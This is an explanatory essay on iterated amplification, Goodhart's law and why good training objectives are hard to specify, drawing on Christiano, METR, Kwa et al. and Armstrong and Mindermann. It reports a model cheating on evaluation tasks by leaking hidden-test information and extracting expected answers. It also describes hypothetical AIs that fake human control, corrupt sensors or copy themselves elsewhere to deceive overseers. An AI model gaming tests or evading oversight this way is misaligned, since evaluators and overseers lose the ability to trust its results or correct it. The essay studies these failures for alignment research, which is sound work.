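# Iterated amplification and the difficulty of specifying a good training objective

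## What problem is iterated amplification meant to solve?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people cannot do well or judge reliably. Paul Christiano meant it as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He and two colleagues published experiments with the method in 2018, while he worked at OpenAI. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to give those answers on its own, and the improved model then helps the person with harder questions. Nobody has to write down a formula for a good answer, which might be an advantage given what such formulas do in ordinary machine learning.

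### How training works

Suppose a shop wants a program to answer its customers' e-mails. The program uses a machine-learning model, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out more or less random, so the first replies are gibberish, and training gradually changes them. In supervised learning, the shop supplies thousands of old e-mails with the replies that good employees wrote, and training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies without examples from the shop. Each reply receives a score called the reward, such as the number of stars the customer gives, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

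The loss and the reward are both training objectives, which are measures that training pushes a model to do well on. A trained model will score well in situations like the ones it trained on, but Christiano grants that it need not be aiming for a high score.

### Where the training signal comes from

Training a model requires someone or something to produce the loss or reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what produces it.

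| Source of the training signal | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| A human | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human scale | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

A training objective is easy to specify for a game like Go. A short program can determine who has won, so a computer can play and score millions of games without human supervision. No short program can determine whether a car is being driven well, but people can demonstrate good driving or judge the car's driving, and a second model can learn a reward function from their judgements. In 2018, most machine learning relied on either labels from people or rewards from a script. Reinforcement learning from human judgements was only starting then, but chatbot developers now use it routinely.

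Neither approach works for designing a transit system, because one person cannot design a good one alone or understand enough of a proposed design to judge how good it is. Christiano and colleagues consider two alternatives. A model could imitate the judgements of human planners, but those judgements may be far from the best available. Or it could learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take about ten years to arrive. In the same paper's toy experiments, supervised learning took tens of millions of examples to master small puzzles, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64, and real transit systems could not supply nearly that many. More data also would not settle which of two designs is better, because that depends on value judgements about which risks to accept and how to weigh one group of passengers against another.

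The bottom row of the table includes economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. The authors knew of no general method for any of these tasks, and iterated amplification is meant to provide one.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When people lack a training objective for what they care about, they usually train on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that rises and falls with it. A shop's star ratings, for example, are a proxy for good service. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, which Christiano and colleagues give in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

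Among the replies that employees ordinarily write, the helpful ones get more stars, so stars are a useful proxy for helpfulness. But training searches well beyond those replies and keeps whatever scores highest. It can find, for example, a five-star reply that falsely tells an angry customer the refund went out this morning. A wider search is more likely to find cases where the score is high because the proxy is wrong, and a more capable model searches more widely. The same proxy can therefore work for a weak model and fail for a strong one.

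The 2018 paper gives an example with higher stakes. Reported user satisfaction may be a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society, but an agent that maximises it by reinforcement learning may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The authors thought that such behaviour could lead to systemic crashes at large scale.

A milder case came in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often enough to make the estimate unreliable. In one task, it included code in its intermediate submissions that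 revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard test setup.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
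| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than twenty, solely because of whether one accepts the score as given. These tasks involve software with automatic tests, which is about as close to the earlier scheme's "algorithm" row as useful work gets, and even there the tests turned out to be a proxy for what the testers wanted.

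The case is limited evidence. METR observed the behaviour in an evaluation and did not trace it back to the reward OpenAI used in training, and it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR would worry *more* if future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. That concern fits Goodhart's law, since the amount of misbehaviour detected is also a proxy for the amount that occurs.

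### Prosaic AI

In November 2016, Christiano argued against counting on a new understanding of intelligence to make goals easy to specify before powerful AI arrives. The problem would be less pressing if we could count on that. He asked readers to consider "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour and that developers build without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. More loosely, prosaic AI is advanced AI built with known kinds of learning methods.

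Christiano expected such a system to come out of reinforcement learning, and he worried that nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes rather than maximise a concrete reward that is easy to calculate. His example is an autonomous organisation, a company run by software, in which a powerful learning system maximises profit as a proxy for what people want. The company makes cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it may also lobby governments, manipulate people and practise extortion, since these can be profitable too. The shareholders do fine as long as they control the computers and the reward signal, and the public does fine as long as the law can restrain such companies. Christiano saw no ready way to maintain either condition once the companies had become much more powerful than their owners and the police.

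One reason to work on aligning prosaic AGI in 2016, when no such system was in sight, was that researchers would learn little by waiting. If prosaic AGI involves no new ideas about intelligence, building it will not give them the missing idea about alignment either. It would supply details, such as which network design works best, but Christiano argued that even crucial details have limited value. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown fact, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. A researcher who bets on that possibility today has *p* times the expected impact of one who already knows the answer. Knowing the answer in advance therefore multiplies the value of the first hours of work by at most 1/*p*, which is a factor of two if *p* is one half.

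He also considered timing. He guessed, using rough heuristics, that an hour of alignment research matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, and AI is also most likely to be prosaic if it arrives early.

Christiano reported that some researchers thought the whole undertaking was probably hopeless, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. They believed that building an aligned AI would most likely require a far deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano answered that an argument that the problem has no solution must rule out every possible approach, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if MIRI's researchers were right, the world badly needed to know, because it would then have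 to rely on coordination between AI developers instead of a technical fix. The two sides still disagreed in August 2019. In AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, and guessed that MIRI's estimate was low but above zero.

In 2016 Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. This was a lower bound, high enough to show that the case deserved attention, and it looks very cautious in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further by reinforcement learning, using vastly more computing power than anyone used in 2016. Some of the engineering is newer than Christiano's argument, but it hardly amounts to a new theory of intelligence. He was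 a little off about the training method, since much of what he expected reinforcement learning to achieve has come from predicting human text. People still disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI; METR, for example, did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. Christiano's argument depends on the answer less than it might seem to, because companies are building and deploying prosaic systems now.

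### What "aligned" means here

Christiano calls an AI "aligned" with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, a narrow definition he spelled out in April 2018. The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys you apples because it believes you like them, when you actually prefer oranges, is mistaken but still aligned with you. A better-informed assistant would be more useful to you without being more aligned.

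He admits that the definition is imprecise. The meaning of "trying" is unclear for a machine, and the meaning of "what the operator wants" is even less clear. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it.

Others use "alignment" more broadly. Christiano said in the AI Impacts interview that MIRI applies the word to an AI that produces good outcomes, and that he had mostly switched to "intent alignment" for his own version to avoid confusion. His narrower definition has the drawback of excluding some harmful failures. An AI that sincerely tries to help could still win people over to a bad moral argument, or give them power faster than their judgement can keep up, and his definition counts these as failures of competence. Christiano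 at first described some of the excluded problems as much less urgent, but he later withdrew that wording and defended the definition as a way to keep separate questions separate. Iterated amplification aims for alignment in his sense, so it is meant to produce an AI with the right motives but not to guarantee that the AI will be wise.

### Why the method has to be cheap

It is easy to build a safe system if it doesn't have to be useful. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) set a harder target, which was to produce an aligned counterpart to whatever AI technique works best, nearly as efficient as the original and remaining so as the underlying techniques improve. In February 2017 he made "nearly" more exact by saying that the fraction of resources used for alignment should shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

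Christiano's main reason for the strict standard was competition. If aligned systems are noticeably slower or more expensive than unaligned ones, every company and country has an incentive to skimp on alignment, and the most capable systems will belong to whoever accepts the most risk. Regulation could prevent this within one country, with some effort. Preventing it between countries would require an agreement that each party could gain by breaking. Christiano expected society to tolerate some disadvantage from using aligned systems, but he wanted to keep it small because a larger one would make the agreement harder to reach. He also thought the strict standard was easier to apply honestly, because people can often tell that a method gives something up but rarely how much.

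Christiano also disagrees with MIRI here. People at MIRI have talked about wanting an AI that could copy a strawberry on request without wrecking anything else. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano said this goal leaves out an essential requirement, that the AI keep up with what other people's AIs can do.

It is reasonable to doubt that any method can meet his standard, or that a good outcome requires it. A method that works but costs 20% more would still be worth having. But the standard explains much of the design of iterated amplification, which keeps ordinary machine learning methods and changes the source of the training signal.

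### From 2016 to 2018

The proposal took shape over about two years. Christiano's argument about prosaic AI dates from November 2016, and the efficiency target from January 2017. In February 2017 he named amplification as one of three research directions for alignment, alongside reliability and reward learning, and remarked that hardly anyone was working on it. By March 2018 there were two descriptions of the approach, titled "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had written a critique of it, which MIRI (2018) published that May with Christiano's replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced Christiano's paper with Shlegeris and Amodei on 22 October. It warned that the idea was at a very early stage and that the only completed experiments were on toy problems.

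## Why would a good training objective already contain a solution to alignment?

Most machine learning projects begin by choosing a training objective, but iterated amplification does not use a written one. With more effort or faster computers, someone might still find a formula for a good transit system or a good economic policy, and a model could then be trained on it in the ordinary way. But such a formula would be at least as hard to find as a solution to alignment that assumes unlimited computing power.

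Christiano gave the core of this argument in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2018), while explaining why people at MIRI thought his approach might be hopeless. On their view, he said, any attempt to align prosaic AI has a step that implicitly assumes a solution to the alignment problem for someone with unlimited computing power. He did not spell out the reasoning, but one can reconstruct it in a few steps.

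### The argument

1. Suppose somebody writes an objective that stays good however strongly anyone optimises it. It gives every possible course of action a score, and the operators really would want the courses of action with the very highest scores.
2. Someone with unlimited computing power does not need machine learning to use this objective. They can write a short program that goes through every possible course of action, calculates each score and carries out whatever scores highest.
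3. Since the objective is good even at the very top, this program does what the operators want. It also picks its actions because they serve the operators, which is about as close as software comes to "trying" in Christiano's definition of alignment.
4. Whoever wrote the objective has therefore solved alignment for anyone with unlimited computing power.
5. Nobody knows how to write an aligned program even with unlimited computing power. So nobody has such an objective yet, and faster computers alone will not supply one.

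Unlike Go, alignment would still be hard with unlimited computing power. A program that plays perfect Go is easy to write, because it can try every possible game to the end and pick a move that leads to a win. Computer Go was hard because that program would take far too long to run.

The program in the argument also has to predict what each course of action would lead to. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), a LessWrong post, explains why alignment researchers often take prediction for granted. Someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles ignores petrol stations until the route is settled, because petrol stations are everywhere. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so johnswentworth likewise takes for granted anything they can provide. Researchers know roughly how to make the best possible predictions if computing power and data are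 unlimited. One method is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs.

Any difficulty that remains after all this may well be hard, and the lack of a good training objective remains. For example, a planner who could foresee every effect a new railway would have on a city would still have to decide whether those effects were desirable.

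The argument leaves open whether a suitable objective exists. It also depends on the assumption that training optimises the objective without limit, which no real training run does. Most of the disagreement is about whether a slightly wrong objective would be good enough in practice.

### An objective that looks good on screen

In March 2018, Christiano described a design for a powerful AI that he expected to be dangerous. He used it as a benchmark, because a safe AI would have to compete with systems like it. The design has three parts that learn at the same time:

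- A generative model predicts what the system will observe after a given series of actions.
- A reward function predicts how people would score a series of actions and the observations expected to follow. It learns from scores that people give to the most promising-looking examples.
- A policy, together with an estimate of how promising each situation is, chooses the actions. It learns roughly as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. A search looks ahead through many possible sequences, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the move that came out best.

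The system's objective is to find actions whose predicted results look good to people. Christiano thought that faithfully optimising this objective would turn out badly. People can follow the reasons for the system's actions while it is weak, but eventually they can't, and they have to judge the actions by whether the results look good. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them.

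Christiano considered two ways to judge the results and thought neither would work. One was to have people score whether humans remain in control. But people can only check whether humans *appear* to be in control and feel that they are. It is very hard to tell whether the humans' information is accurate and their instructions are being followed. An AI can exploit any gap between real and apparent control by taking real control for itself, which will help it produce appealing results later.

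The other option is to score whether the resulting world is good, which means evaluating the whole world far into the future, after people have made many decisions about what kind of world they want. Christiano was confident that a world that looks appealing on a screen is not the same as a good one, and he expected the difference to grow.

Faking good results is also usually easier than achieving them, because there are fewer constraints on what a camera shows than on what the world is like. The AI might secretly cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensors, or copy itself to another server and arrange the corruption from there. Christiano thought people would struggle to spot such plans even if the AI were only as intelligent as a human. Successful deceptions get high scores, so a search for high-scoring actions is partly a search for them.

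*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also describes failures of this kind. It classifies the ways an idealised reinforcement learner can go wrong, including wireheading, where an agent tampers with its own reward signal, and delusion boxes, which feed an agent false observations. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises another plan for steering reinforcement learning agents towards whatever their users want, and predicts that it would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates for as long as it benefits from doing so.

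Christiano was reasoning, without experimental evidence, about a system that nobody had built. He admitted to relying partly on the common intuition that very strong optimisation of a target that isn't quite right will often end badly. This intuition is right in some simple mathematical cases and wrong in others.

### When a small error does harm

Suppose a city has 1,000 designs for a transit system. The true value of each is a random draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The city can't see these values. It sees only a score for each design, which is the true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution, so half of the variance in the scores comes from error. The city picks the design with the highest score.

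On average, the winning score is about 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the winning design is worth about 2.3. In general, the expected value of a design with score *s* is

*s* × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error).

| Number of designs | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average value of the truly best design |
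|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The city will be disappointed, because the design it builds is worth only half its score, but looking at more designs still helps. If the errors are three times as large, the best-scoring of 1,000 designs is worth only about 1.0, but this value still rises with the number of designs. So a proxy can be badly wrong without becoming harmful under strong optimisation.

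The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. One design in a hundred then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. Among 1,000 designs, the largest error is typically about 40, while hardly any true value is above 3, so the design with the largest error nearly always wins. Its true value averages less than 0.1. With a million designs, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the winner is worth almost exactly as much as a design picked at random, so the city loses the benefit it would get from a little selection.

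*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results. An error *X* is heavy-tailed if, as *x* increases, P(*X* > *x*) falls more slowly than the exponential curve e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. Suppose one keeps only options whose scores exceed a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the expected true value of the remaining options falls back to the average for all options. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

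Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. In their example, the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, but selection still fails. The true value is standard normal. Designs with values between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. If the city requires a score above 10, nearly all the designs that pass will be mediocre ones with large positive errors, because a true value of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. As the required score rises, the average true value of the passing designs levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, though it appears to be 1.

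Christiano's benchmark suggests an even worse kind of dependence. Its reward function may be accurate on all its training data and still greatly overrate some situations outside it. He pointed to adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make a model fail, as evidence that models often behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs. The overrated situations may be no worse than others on average, but to reach the strangest of them, the AI needs control over what it observes, and hence over its surroundings. The ones it can reach will therefore tend to be ones where it has gained a lot of power. Christiano thought people might fix this by scoring such situations and adding them to the training data, and that it would be a serious danger only if the reward function proved very hard to correct.

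In experiments published in 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a learned reward too strongly eventually reduced performance on the true objective. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains this result, because the errors in the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

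### Keeping the optimisation weak

If strong optimisation is the problem, developers could optimise less. They already do this when they train chatbots on human judgements. The model gets a reward for outputs that people are likely to prefer, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

expected reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the new model near familiar outputs, where the learned reward is more or less accurate.

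Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not help if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the rewards for the original model's outputs follow the error distribution from the transit example, so that a reward above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. If the new model produces such outputs once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is about 0.01. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. A developer who watched only the reward and the penalty would see a large improvement, although in the second case 99.999% of the outputs would be no better or worse than before. This can't happen with light-tailed rewards, because a small divergence allows only a small increase in average reward.

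The theorem shows that such models exist, but the paper does not claim that training would usually find one. It also tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chatbot, the Starling rewards roughly followed a bell curve. On random text, the results were similar for the Pythia model and ambiguous for Starling.

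The next test was a direct search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would give a chatbot a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average reward by only about 0.02, so it would be a very poor way to cheat. This is encouraging evidence about two small models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

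Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out heavy tails, but some real values are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward stops changing beyond some maximum profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Weak optimisation is a sensible precaution, but it loses some value even when it works. In the transit example with normal errors, a city that looks at only 10 designs gets half the value of one that looks at 1,000. Christiano wanted aligned systems to keep up with unaligned ones, and a developer who accepts this loss may fall behind one who doesn't. The developer also has to know when to stop, but cannot tell from the score when further optimisation has become harmful, so they need some other measure of what people want.

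### Revising the objective as the model improves

A training objective only has to be good enough for the model being trained, as long as a better objective is ready before the model becomes capable enough to exploit the current one. Iterated amplification attempts this by giving the person who judges the model help from copies of it, so the judge should improve along with the model. Christiano hoped that the judge would always be somewhat more capable than the model in training.

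This avoids the demanding assumption at the start of the argument, since nobody has to write an objective that stays good under unlimited optimisation. But it doesn't avoid the whole problem. If every revision is good enough for the next model, someone with unlimited computing power could continue the series indefinitely. The complete procedure would then determine what a very powerful AI should do, even though nobody had written the answer down. Christiano describes this limit as HCH, in which a person can consult endless copies of themselves.

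In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano described MIRI's perspective. The crucial step is that a group somehow makes better decisions than any of its members could alone, and explaining how it could do this while staying aligned may be as hard as the original problem. MIRI's supporters could conclude that researchers should solve that conceptual problem before working on the machine learning. Christiano agreed that the problem was closely related to MIRI's research on ideal reasoning, but guessed that MIRI's work was several times less effective at answering his question than work aimed directly at it would be.

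Writing an objective means defining good decisions in advance for every situation. Under the revision strategy, a judge only has to compare particular decisions, often with the help of an explanation. This is useful because people can sometimes recognise a good transit plan without being able to define one. But the unlimited-computation argument doesn't show whether enough of these comparisons would produce a trustworthy judgement of something no individual understands.

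### Is the unlimited case too hard?

Unlimited computing power might introduce problems that real systems never face. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, John Maxwell mentioned the "malign universal prior", a proposed problem with Solomonoff induction. Some of the programs it considers might contain intelligent agents that could try to manipulate its predictions for their own purposes. Nobody expects to run Solomonoff induction, so it is unclear how much a developer of real AI should worry about this.

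johnswentworth replied that removing a constraint can never make a problem harder. Anyone who can align an AI with limited computing power can align one with unlimited computing power by leaving the extra power unused. If Solomonoff induction causes trouble, the developer is free not to use it. A difficulty counts as a hard one only if nobody knows how to avoid it by *any* method, even with all the computing power in the world.

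This is correct, but it also limits what the original argument can establish. Unlimited computing power makes the problem easier, but the argument also requires an objective that is safe when a program searches every possible action and takes the highest-scoring one. Real alignment methods may not meet that additional requirement. If iterated amplification works on ordinary computers, it would also solve alignment for someone with unlimited computing power, who could run the same procedure. Even then, there might still be no objective that is safe to maximise.

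A perfect objective would solve alignment in the unlimited case, but we might also solve alignment without finding one. MIRI can reasonably take the lack of such an objective as a sign that we don't understand something important, but it is weak evidence that prosaic AI cannot be aligned.

### Models that already know what people want

Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing and usually give sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Perhaps developers could ask one whether people would want a given outcome and use its answer as the objective. This makes it less obvious that human values are too complicated for anyone to specify. In many early discussions of AI risk, people assumed that they were, and that an AI would therefore get a simplified version and pursue it to a terrible conclusion. The debate on the "value misspecification argument" is about how much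 language models weaken this older case.

People who share MIRI's pessimism reply that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. They expect reality to correct false beliefs, since an AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably make mistakes in economics too. But a wrong preference doesn't have to cause mistakes. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi could work out that it should please its programmers for now, and it would get the same training scores as one that sincerely wanted to please them. An AI with half the capabilities it needs will also tend to want the rest, but having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half.

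Critics of this reply point out that developers decide what training corrects. They can penalise cruelty or deception just as they penalise false predictions, and can give more detailed feedback as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn that lying to Nazis is acceptable. This is a good answer for situations that training covers, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can take actions unlike anything in its training, since two models with identical scores may have different goals.

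Much of this debate is about what goals a trained model will have, rather than whether its training objective was good. Someone could accept all of the critics' case and still doubt that it is safe to optimise plans for a language model's rating. That rating is another score, and a powerful search for plans that score well will also find plans the model has rated highly by mistake. A model trained on human writing may also share people's blind spots about plans that nobody understands.

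Knowing what people want doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating on its software tasks, could presumably have explained why the testers would object to copying the expected answer from hidden source code. Language models have made it much easier to produce an objective that works under mild optimisation, but nobody has yet shown that such an objective would still work if the system optimising it were much more capable than the model doing the judging.

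### Why a good objective is still not enough

An objective that stays good however strongly anyone optimises it might still be useless for training, because the scores could arrive far too slowly, as they do for real transit systems. The program with unlimited computing power avoids this problem because it can predict every result in full detail before it chooses. Real developers need an objective that is both good and easy to calculate, and they may have to make it worse to make it easier to calculate.

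A trained model also chooses its actions differently from the program in the argument. The program scores every action and takes the one with the highest score, so the objective determines what it does. A trained network may be optimising for something else that happens to score well on its training examples. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gave this problem, inner misalignment, as MIRI's other main reason for thinking that prosaic AI could not be made safe. The problem would remain even if developers could infer the objective from human behaviour instead of writing it.

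## Can the objective be read off human behaviour instead?

If nobody can write down what people want, a program might still work it out by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. An AI can then optimise that reward. Economists do something similar when they infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy.

To infer a reward from behaviour, the program needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how somebody with a given reward would act. The usual rules assume that people always choose the best option, or that they usually do but make random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward does little harm if the aim is only to copy somebody's skill. For example, a car can learn to drive well from a reward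 that misdescribes the driver's motives. The error matters much more if an AI will use the reward to make plans that its user would never have thought of.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano thought this approach especially promising, partly because researchers could start building and testing such systems immediately. But he doubted one assumption, that a person is an imperfect rational agent whose real values a program can extract. To isolate that assumption, he posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which a program has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". As in the unlimited-computation argument, faster computers or more data cannot remove any difficulty that remains.

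Christiano considered even this version far from solved. The table is a perfect model of the person, but an AI that follows it will only do what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the AI has to depart from the table where the person would make a mistake, so it needs a model of those mistakes. He wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply one, because it scores models by how well they predict, and no error model can predict better than the table.

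Simple models of human error work in narrow domains. A driver going from one place to another behaves more or less rationally, and random noise explains most of the deviations. Christiano doubted that such models would extend to designing a city or running a company. He expected a full description of how people fall short of rationality to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. It is also unclear what goal people are imperfectly pursuing. The most likely principled answer to "what is the human brain optimizing?" is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf. Christiano thought cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

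### Crisps or an apple

Suppose somebody buys a snack every day and picks crisps (A) over an apple (B) 70% of the time. A common behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, gives the chance of picking A as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the rewards from the two snacks and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If crisps are better by 1 and β is 0.85, the chance is 70%. It is also 70% if the *apple* is better by 1 and β is −0.85, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, perhaps because the crisps are next to the till. A third person might not care at all and reach for crisps seven days in ten out of habit.

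| Explanation | Better snack for this person | Chance of picking crisps | What a helpful AI should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers crisps, with some noise | Crisps | 70% | Crisps |
| Prefers the apple, but chooses badly | Apple | 70% | An apple |
| Has no preference, only a habit | Neither | 70% | Either |

Observing a million more days of shopping would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't favour any row. An AI meant to help the person has to choose between the rows, whereas one that merely imitates the person can buy crisps 70% of the time without choosing.

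The shop could experiment by moving the apples to the till, and the person might then buy apples 70% of the time. This would show that position matters, but not whether the person is careless or values the convenience. One could also ask the person which they prefer. If they say "I'd rather have the apple", that might be their real preference or only what they think they ought to say. Christiano's table already contains the results of all these experiments and the answers to all these questions, but the program still has to interpret them.

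### Occam's razor

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this preference for simplicity would help infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The program is given complete information about the person's behaviour π and the environment. It has to find a planner and reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π.

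Without further assumptions, every reward function *R* fits human behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the human policy π. An AI with this little information about the reward function can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

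Armstrong and Mindermann then add a preference for simplicity. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can turn any pair that fits into π, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But short programs can also turn π into these three pairs:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
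- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be, but none is useful. An AI that accepted the second would only imitate the person, and one that accepted the third would do anything except what the person would do. Even a pair that describes somebody's values sensibly has a reversed version that is about as simple and produces the same behaviour. In that version, the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

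These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations they use, such as changing a sign or taking a maximum, add at most a small constant to a program's length. "About as simple" means within that constant, which could still matter. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, as it does in Solomonoff induction, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter theory about a thousand times as likely as the longer one. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the correct pair is the shorter one.

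The authors also conjecture that a sensible pair is much more complex than the three useless ones, in which case simplicity would count against it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of human bias would have to include many such details. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person from one occasion to another. This is reasonable evidence, but the main worry doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't be enough to identify a person's values if it can't reliably distinguish them from their exact opposite.

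This kind of ambiguity is harmless in most of science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, notes that when two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But for an AI that acts on someone's behalf, two such theories can imply opposite actions.

### What people assume about each other

People guess each other's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. If a friend walks into a glass door, people assume he did it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simple theories. They call these "normative assumptions", and they hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would let a program infer the rest.

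One candidate attributes irrationality to a lack of computation. On this view, people want sensible things but don't have time to work out how to get them. Suppose a patient picks a homeopathic pill when hurried and a conventional one after spending an afternoon reading the medical evidence. A program that gives more weight to considered choices will conclude, roughly as a sympathetic friend would, that the patient wants to get well and was wrong about how. Optimists add that if human scholars could eventually understand an alien species' values by studying it for generations, a computer could presumably do the same.

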